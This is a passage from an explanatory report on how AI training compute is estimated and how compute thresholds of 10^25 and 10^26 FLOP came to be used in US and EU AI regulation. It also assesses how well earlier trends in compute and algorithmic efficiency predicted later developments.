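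$$C \approx 6 \times N \times rN = 6rN^2$$

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *N* counts only those active ones. Nesov had assumed 650 billion of them and 120 tokens for each:

$$6 \times 120 \times (650 \times 10^9)^2 \approx 3.0 \times 10^{26}$$

To estimate *N*, Nesov considered the likely profit margin on running the model, which also required an assumption about how efficiently Anthropic used its chips. If the chips do less useful work than an estimator assumes, the same running cost implies a smaller model. After new information from Anthropic, Nesov lowered the assumed efficiency and suggested 450 billion active parameters with 60 tokens each:

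$$6 \times 60 \times (450 \times 10^9)^2 \approx 7.3 \times 10^{25}$$

The estimate fell fourfold although neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two. Compute depends on the square of the parameter count, so cutting that count by less than a third halves the total. Nesov also decided that Anthropic had probably used a more precise number format, which halves a chip's speed, so the estimated number of chips fell only by half, from about 50,000 to 25,000.

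Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another of the scaling-law researchers, added that the figure included training after the main run.

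Kaplan's statement gives outsiders an upper limit for most models but not a figure for any particular model. Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models could still be above that limit. The fourfold change is therefore one estimator's revised guess, and the true error could be larger or smaller.

Even so, the direction of the errors matters for the trend. If public estimates were accurate in 2020 and gradually became four times too high by 2026 for every leading company, growth that appeared to be fivefold a year would really have been about fourfold. Kaplan was writing only about Anthropic, so this example illustrates the risk and can't be used to correct the published rate.

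### What the labs began to publish again

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's pretraining loss for models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki proposed that each company agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on this loss, until it could better understand and monitor its models. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and remarked that labs rarely share such data.

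Outsiders still can't put the two companies' curves on one scale, because the companies measure loss on different text. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining loss alone could encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning instead.

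Anthropic had started to publish other internal measurements that year. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well staff can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Outsiders can't get this information from papers, prices or satellite images. The company again chooses what to measure, though it plans to let independent evaluators work inside it and check the results.

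### How independent the outsiders are

Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor. Its *Our funding* page lists about $50 million in large donations with stated amounts, roughly 95% of it from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. One grant, in October 2026, was for $22.7 million. Girish Sastry, who co-authored OpenAI's compute analysis, gave $100,000 for research on robotics.

AI companies have also been customers of Epoch. OpenAI hired it to develop FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and later paid for an audit of the benchmark's data. Google DeepMind and xAI had it evaluate models, and Anthropic paid for a small benchmark pilot. Epoch does not list the amounts. It also invests some of its money in AI and chip companies, reasoning that if AI advances quickly, the investments will pay for more research when it is most needed.

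None of this shows that a client or investment changed an estimate. The contracts mostly concern benchmarks and model tests, and anyone can check much of the compute data. Epoch says it does not lobby or recommend policies, promises to disclose company sponsorship and access to data, and considers whether it will have full editorial independence before accepting work. Still, a group that estimates what companies don't disclose has some reason to stay on good terms with them, because they can offer it contracts and information.

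More access doesn't solve this problem. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where Anthropic had removed material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of data they can't see, whereas they can follow the arithmetic behind Epoch's compute estimates, even though the inputs may be guesses.

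## From compute trends to legal thresholds

Since October 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have used training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. Most of their rules apply above one of two thresholds, 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The higher threshold is about 1.2 million petaflop/s-days, OpenAI's old unit, or roughly 320 times the compute used to train GPT-3. On the trendline that Lohn and Musser extended from OpenAI's 2018 analysis, a model would have reached it around the end of 2021. By public estimates, no model had reached it when the threshold appeared in a legal text almost two years later.

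### How 10^26 reached the White House

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed special rules for general-purpose models that might be able to cause severe harm to the public. Nobody could tell in advance which planned models would have such abilities, so the paper suggested starting with models that took a very large amount of compute, perhaps more than any earlier model. A footnote puts this amount at 10^26 FLOP and cites an Our World in Data chart of the dataset that Sevilla and colleagues started and Epoch AI now maintains.

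Other parts of the paper rely on the earlier measurements. One appendix uses Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to explain why more compute should keep producing better models. A footnote uses Epoch AI's figures for computation per dollar to estimate that 10^26 FLOP would cost nearly $100 million or more. Jess Whittlestone, who had proposed government monitoring with Clark in 2021, was a main author, and Miles Brundage of OpenAI also contributed.

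When the White House's science office asked for advice on AI policy, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) replied with *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*. They recommended that developers report training runs above a certain threshold and that sellers of computing power check who their largest customers are. Lennart Heim, a co-author of the three-eras study, helped write the reply. It cites Kaplan's scaling laws, Ganguli's work on sudden abilities, and an unpublished paper that came out in 2024 as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. That paper's lead author, Girish Sastry, had worked on OpenAI's original compute analysis.

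Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, contained a version of both recommendations and set its threshold at 10^26. The White House had therefore received advice based on these measurements, but the order cites no source for the number. The timing and the matching recommendations are good evidence that it came from the July paper, though officials could also have heard it from AI companies, which were negotiating voluntary safety commitments with the White House that summer.

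Anderljung and colleagues had chosen 10^26, a number above the largest known training runs, without any evidence that models became dangerous at that level. They wrote that their definition was too imprecise for regulation and that they had no definite recommendation.

The number's spread to state bills is easier to trace. The order used the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", and four state bills, two from California and one each from New York and Illinois, use the same phrase after 10^26. The connection to Europe's lower number is weaker. A recital (an explanatory passage) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for an initial threshold that officials would adjust for algorithmic improvements. The recital does not mention Hernandez and Brown, who had measured the effect of such improvements. Sevilla and Heim's study for the European Commission appeared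 in 2025, after the number had become law.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None until the Commerce Department wrote its own | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission can designate other models | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
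| California SB 53 | 10^26 | More duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | More duties above $500 million in revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | More duties above $500 million in revenue | Disclosure from January 2027, audits from January 2028 |

The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), mainly required developers to tell the government about their current and planned training, how they protected a model from theft, who held its parameters, and how it had performed in safety tests. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA was a thousand times lower than the general one.

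Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing capacity. The reporting threshold was 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days, or in about five weeks at a third of that speed. Officials could therefore have learned of a cluster able to train a covered model before anyone had used it to train one.

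This order used compute as a stopgap for identifying models that could, for example, make it substantially easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. The Commerce Department was supposed to define better technical conditions and keep them up to date. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, now marks it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

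The EU set a lower compute threshold, with heavier duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a page with the text in force in July 2026, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Such a model counts as having systemic risk, so its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception.

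The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data among the factors the Commission must consider. By February 2025, several leading models were over the threshold, according to Epoch AI figures cited in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025).

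California's SB 1047 would have gone further than the order by requiring developers to safeguard against catastrophic harm. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

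Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53 kept the compute threshold but changed most of the duties to duties to publish, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) describes it as a law about transparency and reporting. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic facts when releasing it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

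New York started with a stricter law and then moved towards California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records that the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will carry out the law. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

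The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, bars large developers from operating a covered model in the state from January 2027 unless they have filed a disclosure statement. Starting a year later, they must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, must see unredacted documents, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other two states requires independent audits.

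### Placing a model against the thresholds

A developer can estimate where a model will fall before training it. The method is the rule from the scaling-law work, 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Meta published the size and training data of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (405 \times 10^9) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

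That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The model therefore falls under the EU's presumption of systemic risk, but on this estimate it is not a "frontier model" in California, New York or Illinois.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | 6*ND* | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | No | No |
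| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| A trillion-parameter model under Hoffmann's rule | 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

GPT-3 is far below both general thresholds, but a model of its size trained on DNA instead of web text would have used three times the compute in the executive order's biological threshold. The trillion-parameter model would have reached SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations after training on another 5 trillion tokens, about a quarter as much text as in its original training. Ordinary customers who adapt a model to their own documents use far less.

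The estimate must also include later training, because the three state laws count any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer adds. In reinforcement learning, the model generates practice answers, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and then trains on them, which takes about 6. At this combined rate of 8 FLOP per parameter per token, Meta's model could train on about 19 trillion tokens of practice answers before its total reached 10^26. That is more text than was used in its original training, so in 2024 this stage rarely decided whether a model was covered. It matters more now that developers use much more of their compute for it.

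### The case for counting operations

Training compute is useful to regulators mainly because developers know it early. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that companies carefully plan the compute for a large run, for technical and financial reasons, so they can work out whether a law will apply before they start. California's definition covers a developer that has begun training and intends to pass the threshold. No one can test a model's abilities until the model exists, and by then a thief could already have copied it.

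A count of operations is also simple and hard to dispute. Two experts may disagree over whether a model is good enough at chemistry to be dangerous, but they should get nearly the same count from its training records. Heim and Leonie Koessler made this case in 2024, concluding that training compute was the best available first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with ability and outsiders can in principle verify it. They did not want regulators to use it alone to decide which safety measures a model needs.

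The third advantage is that the law doesn't cover small developers. At the price Anderljung and colleagues assumed, roughly 10^18 FLOP per dollar, training a model at the American threshold cost about $100 million, and at the European one about $10 million. A university group with $1 million could reach only a tenth of the European threshold. SB 1047's supporters made this argument in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, promising that the vast majority of AI startups would have little or no new work to do.

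The measurements from 2018 to 2022 support the first two of these points well, but they give much less support to any particular number.

### Weak links between compute and danger

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who had contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued in 2024 that the compute thresholds governments had written were shortsighted and likely to fail. She thought that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that anyone who sets a threshold overestimates how well people can predict which abilities appear at which scale.

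The research on sudden abilities supports this. In Wei and colleagues' catalogue, the compute at which different abilities appeared varied by a factor of 28,000. Anderljung and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the same research. They reasoned that if nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will arrive, regulators should look closely at every model larger than those they already understand. Both arguments are sound. Unpredictability is a good reason to have some filter, but it also means that research can't determine whether the filter belongs at 10^25, 10^26 or somewhere else.

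Newsom made a related objection in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to large models regardless of where people used them, even for trivial jobs. He wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which OpenAI's graph provided only for compute.

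SB 53, which Newsom signed, does little about small models. It covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so it excludes specialised biology models of any size. Biden's order included a lower threshold meant to cover such models, but none of the three state laws does. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Newsom's change of position makes more sense as a judgement about burdens. An imprecise threshold does less harm when it requires developers to publish a document than when it requires them to meet a strict safety standard.

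A fixed number also invites developers to stop just short of it. By Kaplan and colleagues' compute law, a company that cut a planned run by 10% would raise the model's loss by only about half a percent:

$$0.9^{-0.050} \approx 1.005$$

Users would not notice. Publishing a safety plan costs so little that few companies would bother to avoid it, but they would be more tempted to avoid annual audits and heavier duties.

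Two developers could also split the training of a model. Anderljung and colleagues worried that one might release a model trained to just below the threshold, and another might download it and train it further. If the first used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the second added 2 × 10^25, the finished model would be above 10^26. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute on the model, and on a plain reading neither company meets that definition. The 2023 paper suggested light requirements for anyone releasing a model within a factor of 10 or 100 of the threshold, but no state adopted them.

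Training compute is hard to verify in practice. Nesov first guessed that Claude Opus 4 used three times the American threshold, then revised the guess to below the threshold. Someone without access to a company's records can't enforce a rule with that much uncertainty. The state laws mostly leave developers to work out whether they are covered, and Illinois's auditors will examine only companies that already count as large frontier developers.

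### Compute spent after training

Some of a model's ability comes from what people do with it after training. Anderljung and colleagues listed several ways to get more from a finished model, such as asking it to reason step by step or connecting it to a calculator or search engine. None of these methods increases its training compute.

Longer reasoning is the most important of them today. A model that writes a hundred times as much text before answering a hard question uses about a hundred times as much compute on that answer. A company could therefore train a model below the threshold and get better results by running it longer. The compute thresholds in all these laws apply to training, so the regulator would see no change.

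Someone who wants dangerous help from a model in this way has to pay for the extra compute on every question, whereas training is a one-time cost. This expense limits how many people can use the ability, but it offers little protection if a single answer could do great harm.

A developer can also transfer ability from a large model to a small one through distillation, in which the small model learns from the large model's outputs. According to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, New York's original law covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment dropped this clause when it adopted California's definition. That looks like a mistake, because distillation is one of the few ways a small model could quickly gain a large one's abilities. A law that mentions distillation can cover such a model without lowering the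 threshold for everyone else.

### What three years do to a fixed threshold

A number in a statute stays where it is while algorithms improve. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor *g* each year, then matching a model that once took *C*₀ will take, after *t* years,

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{g^{t}}$$

The estimates of *g* from OpenAI and Epoch AI give very different results over three years, roughly the time since Biden's order:

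| Estimated rate | Saving over three years | To match an older 10^26 model | To match an older 10^25 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 16 months (OpenAI, image recognition) | 4.8-fold | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Halving every 9 months (Epoch AI, image recognition) | 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| Sixfold a year (Epoch AI, recent models) | 216-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

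At the slowest rate, a developer in late 2026 could match the 10^26 FLOP model of 2023 with a fifth of the compute. The new model would fall below every American threshold but above the EU's. At the fastest rate, the developer would need only about one and a half times the compute used to train GPT-3. The actual saving for any given ability could lie anywhere in this range, and a small developer may not get all of it, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the largest gains grow with scale. But even the slowest rate would make a threshold set in 2023 a poor guide to what models can do in 2026. The most direct evidence that this has happened is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

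Anderljung and colleagues foresaw the problem and suggested a threshold that falls automatically, by a formula tied to benchmark scores. They compared it to dollar amounts in American law that rise with consumer prices. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, a threshold that began at 10^26 would drop to 4.6 × 10^23 in three years, and at 2023 prices a run of that size costs less than half a million dollars. The law would then cover startups and university groups, which would need lawyers. If algorithms keep improving this fast, a regulator will eventually have to choose between tying the threshold to a fixed level of danger and exempting small developers.

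There may also be a reason to raise the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counted only a handful of models above 10^26 in mid-2026 but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, the threshold will soon cover many models that are nowhere near the most advanced. The projections may be too high if they rest on the kind of public estimates that proved too high for Anthropic.

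The laws do not specify whether thresholds should rise or fall over time. The Commission can amend the EU threshold to take account of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" so that it reflects the state of the art. Better algorithms make a model of a given size more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper hardware lets more companies train large models without making any of those models more capable, so there is a case for raising the threshold if the aim is to cover only the leaders.

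SB 1047 would have loosened automatically as compute got cheaper, because it covered only models that exceeded both a compute threshold and a $100 million cost threshold. According to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not the cost threshold, which would have risen with inflation. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, a training run that cost $100 million at the start would cost $25 million four years later, and the law would no longer cover it.

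### Revenue tests and capability tests

The state laws now use revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. New York's first version used a definition based on compute, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the revenue test narrowed the group of developers with extra obligations. Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and a firm with $500 million in annual revenue can afford a compliance department.

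Revenue is a bad measure of danger. A new company could raise several billion dollars, train one of the world's most capable models and sell nothing. It would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about a released model, but it would not need a published safety plan or, in Illinois, an audit. New York's original approach would have been more likely to cover such a company, because it would spend heavily on compute long before it had customers.

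Tests of ability are meant to measure the danger itself. An early version of SB 1047, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, defined a "hazardous capability" as one that would make certain harms significantly easier to cause than they would be without the model. Examples included weapons that cause mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage. Applying this definition requires comparing what people can do with and without the model. The experiment is demanding, and nobody can run it in full for a biological weapon. Trump's June 2026 order also relies on tests of ability.

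Anderljung and colleagues considered a rule that avoids some of this work, under which regulators would cover only new models likely to exceed the most capable model that tests had shown to be safe. The rule would update automatically and cover fewer models as regulators learned more. But someone would have to predict before training whether a new model would be more capable than the old one, and a new algorithm or dataset could make that prediction wrong. The prediction would also require the information that companies most want to keep secret.

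The newer laws combine the two approaches. Regulators use compute to decide which models to look at, and developers then have to say which abilities they consider dangerous and how they test for them. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommended, and it is sensible as long as the compute threshold still captures the right models. That is now doubtful in the United States, where the threshold is fixed at 10^26. The EU is better placed because its threshold is lower and the Commission can add models that fall below it.

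By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model so that it covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, and whether outsiders can check. A compute threshold makes it easy for developers to tell in advance. Outsiders could check more easily if developers had to publish their training compute, which SB 53 does not require.

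## How well the measurements predicted later developments

Anyone who sets a compute threshold has to guess how fast compute and algorithms will change. Enough time has passed to check the guesses that people could have made from the measurements of 2018 to 2022. If a trend did not continue to 2026, that counts, in fairness, against the researchers who measured it only if they expected it to last that long.

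### Training compute

OpenAI's compute trend missed by the widest margin. AlexNet took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and 300,000 times that is 1,740, close to what AlphaGo Zero used in October 2017. December 2026 is 110 months later, so a doubling every 3.4 months gives

$$1{,}740 \times 2^{110/3.4} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{12} \text{ petaflop/s-days}$$

or about 8 × 10^32 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, so the extrapolation is 1.6 million times too high.

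No existing hardware could do a run of that size. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* lists the largest known AI data centre as having the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. At a third of its rated speed, the site could repeat Grok 4's training in about 12 days, but the extrapolated run would take about 50,000 years.

Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero makes the prediction look worse because that model was so far above the trend. Lohn and Musser's trendline rises from about 36 petaflop/s-days in October 2017 to 2 × 10^11 in December 2026, which is still 34,000 times Grok 4's compute. Companies may have trained larger models since Grok 4 without publishing enough for an estimate, but even if the record had kept growing fivefold a year after that, the trendline would be more than 3,000 times too high. Training runs reached Grok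 4's level of compute roughly three years later than the trendline implied, and more than four years later than an extrapolation from AlphaGo Zero would suggest.

Amodei and Hernandez made no forecast in OpenAI's post, suggesting only that the trend could last several more years. Brockman, however, told Congress to expect five more years of growth at the same pace, which would have meant a 100,000-fold increase by 2023. Grok 4, released in 2025, used only about 3,300 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

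The growth rates that Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022 can be tested in the same way. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest models of October 2021, took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train by the usual 6*ND* rule. At their overall doubling time of 5.7 months, training compute would reach 2 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, within a factor of 2.5 of the estimate for Grok 4. At their separate doubling time of 9.9 months for the very largest models, it would reach only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 25 times too low. This is another reason to doubt that large models followed a trend of their own.

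Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months.

OpenAI had also claimed that the compute used to train a single model was the number most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. This has held up over long periods, but training compute is less reliable for comparing two recent models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. Kaplan's disclosure that some of Anthropic's leading models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train is further evidence of this.

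### Whether cost stopped the growth

Carey and then Lohn and Musser had warned that the trend in training compute would soon become unaffordable. They were right that it could not last, but it ended before any company came near the limits they had calculated. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to track the record cost of a training run, counting hardware and energy. That record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, which is still far below Carey's ceiling of $20 billion for a company.

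Carey's formula can be run again with current figures. Epoch AI puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.8 years, compared with every 1.1 to 1.4 years in Carey's original calculation. If the most expensive run now costs $500 million, then

$$\log_{10}\left(\frac{20{,}000}{500}\right) \times 1.8 \approx 2.9 \text{ years}$$

A company would reach the ceiling in about 2029. Poleg's record has grown more slowly, roughly doubling each year since GPT-4, which would move the date to late 2031. A record rises only when somebody breaks it, and these costs are estimates, so the difference between the two rates may not mean much.

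Lohn and Musser's warning about chips is harder to dismiss, though their dates were wrong. They calculated that by December 2025 a single model on the old trendline would need every AI chip in the world for three years. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute for research, training and customers combined. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. If both rates continue, the largest runs' share of the supply will double each year, which can't go on for long.

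Companies have partly got around this by training for longer, which OpenAI did not include in its 2018 list of the causes of growth. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs. It thinks runs could stop getting longer around 2027, because a company that trains for too long ends up with a model that uses outdated methods and chips. If "a third" means a third of the doublings, growth would then fall from fivefold to about threefold a year, unless companies made up the difference with more chips.

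Lohn and Musser expected growth in compute to slow rather than stop, and algorithms to supply more of the progress. This has proved the most accurate of the early statements about compute.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. If that had continued from May 2019, the date of their last record, the requirement would have fallen about 50-fold more by December 2026. Nobody has kept up their series, so there is no direct test. The closest substitutes are later estimates for other targets:

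| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Halving time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Accuracy on ImageNet, at many levels | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of language models | about 8 months | about 3-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | about 4.6 months | 6-fold |

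Erdil and Besiroglu also concluded that better algorithms had contributed roughly as much to image recognition as the growth in compute had.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared more than 200 language-model results from 2012 to 2023 on standard text-prediction tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) summarises their finding as a threefold gain in efficiency per year. Gundlach and colleagues cite it as 22,000-fold over ten years, which means the compute needed for the same performance halved every 8.3 months.

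The sixfold figure comes from the paper on benchmarks by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models to place models and benchmarks on one scale. A model with capability *C* scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty is also *C*, more on easier benchmarks and less on harder ones. They then related capability to training compute, *F*:

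$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of its algorithms. If *b* rises by 0.297 in a year and *k* is 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 5.9$$

The estimate's main weakness is *k*, which the researchers could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first two families imply gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, and the third, Llama 3.1, implies 20-fold. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range is 1- to 50-fold. Without Llama 3.1, the result would be much closer to the estimate for language models.

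Hernandez and Brown declined to say whether their trend would continue. They wrote that credible forecasting would take a lot of work, and that they would rather leave it out than do it badly. They suspected that similar tasks with similar investment would show similar rates of improvement, but most later estimates are faster. They also suggested that algorithms might improve faster than hardware in areas with heavy investment, which has generally been true. According to Epoch AI, the amount of AI computing that a dollar buys has grown about 49% a year since 2023, well below any of the annual gains in the table.

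### Why the efficiency estimates differ

A change of target explains some of the spread, as Erdil and Besiroglu had shown for ImageNet, but scale seems to matter more. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in language models between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on scale, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 that a developer would get at any scale.

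Most of the scale-dependent gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch accounts for 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale, or almost 600-fold by itself. Most of the rest comes from DeepMind's correction of the balance between model size and training data. For small models, trained with 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the same decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give.

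Progress in algorithms was therefore much less regular than a halving time suggests. A forecaster who extends one of these rates assumes that inventions as valuable as the transformer will appear about as often as they did in the past.

Better training data is another source of disagreement. Hernandez and Brown excluded its effect by design, training every network on the same images, but most later studies compare models trained on different data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of data and training recipes separately. They trained models on combinations of published recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a compute budget of 10^19 FLOP, newer data had the same effect as 12 times more compute, and newer recipes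 had the same effect as 3.7 times more.

If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, which happens to equal OpenAI's figure for seven years of image recognition. The recipes alone halved the compute requirement only every 38 months. The experiments were small and the benchmark scores were noisy, so large models may have gained more from new recipes, as Gundlach's results suggest.

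The sixfold estimate may also include gains that don't come from more efficient training. Many of the newest models it covers reason at length before they answer, which uses compute after training. The calculation counts only training compute, so the resulting gains appear as improvements in algorithms.

Some much larger figures describe the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability, which has fallen between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes part of this to cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and developers spending more on training to make models cheaper to run. After adjusting for hardware, it estimates a 3.2-fold annual gain from algorithms on one science benchmark, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

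Combined, OpenAI's two trends predicted later growth in effective compute surprisingly well. Compute growing 11.5-fold a year and efficiency growing 1.7-fold would have increased effective compute about 19-fold a year. The later figures of fivefold for compute and three- to sixfold for efficiency give 15- to 30-fold. The match was luck, since the compute trend was too fast and the efficiency trend too slow. Multiplying the later rates is also questionable. If efficiency gains grow with scale, some of the measured improvement in algorithms happened only because companies were training larger models.

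### What scaling laws predicted about later models

The best evidence for scaling laws as a forecasting method comes from GPT-4. According to its technical report of March 2023, OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same methods, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a power law with a floor to their losses on a set of its own code that was not in the training data:

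$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any results from the run, and the prediction closely matched the actual loss. This is a stronger test than fitting a curve to models that already exist, but outsiders couldn't repeat it because OpenAI showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

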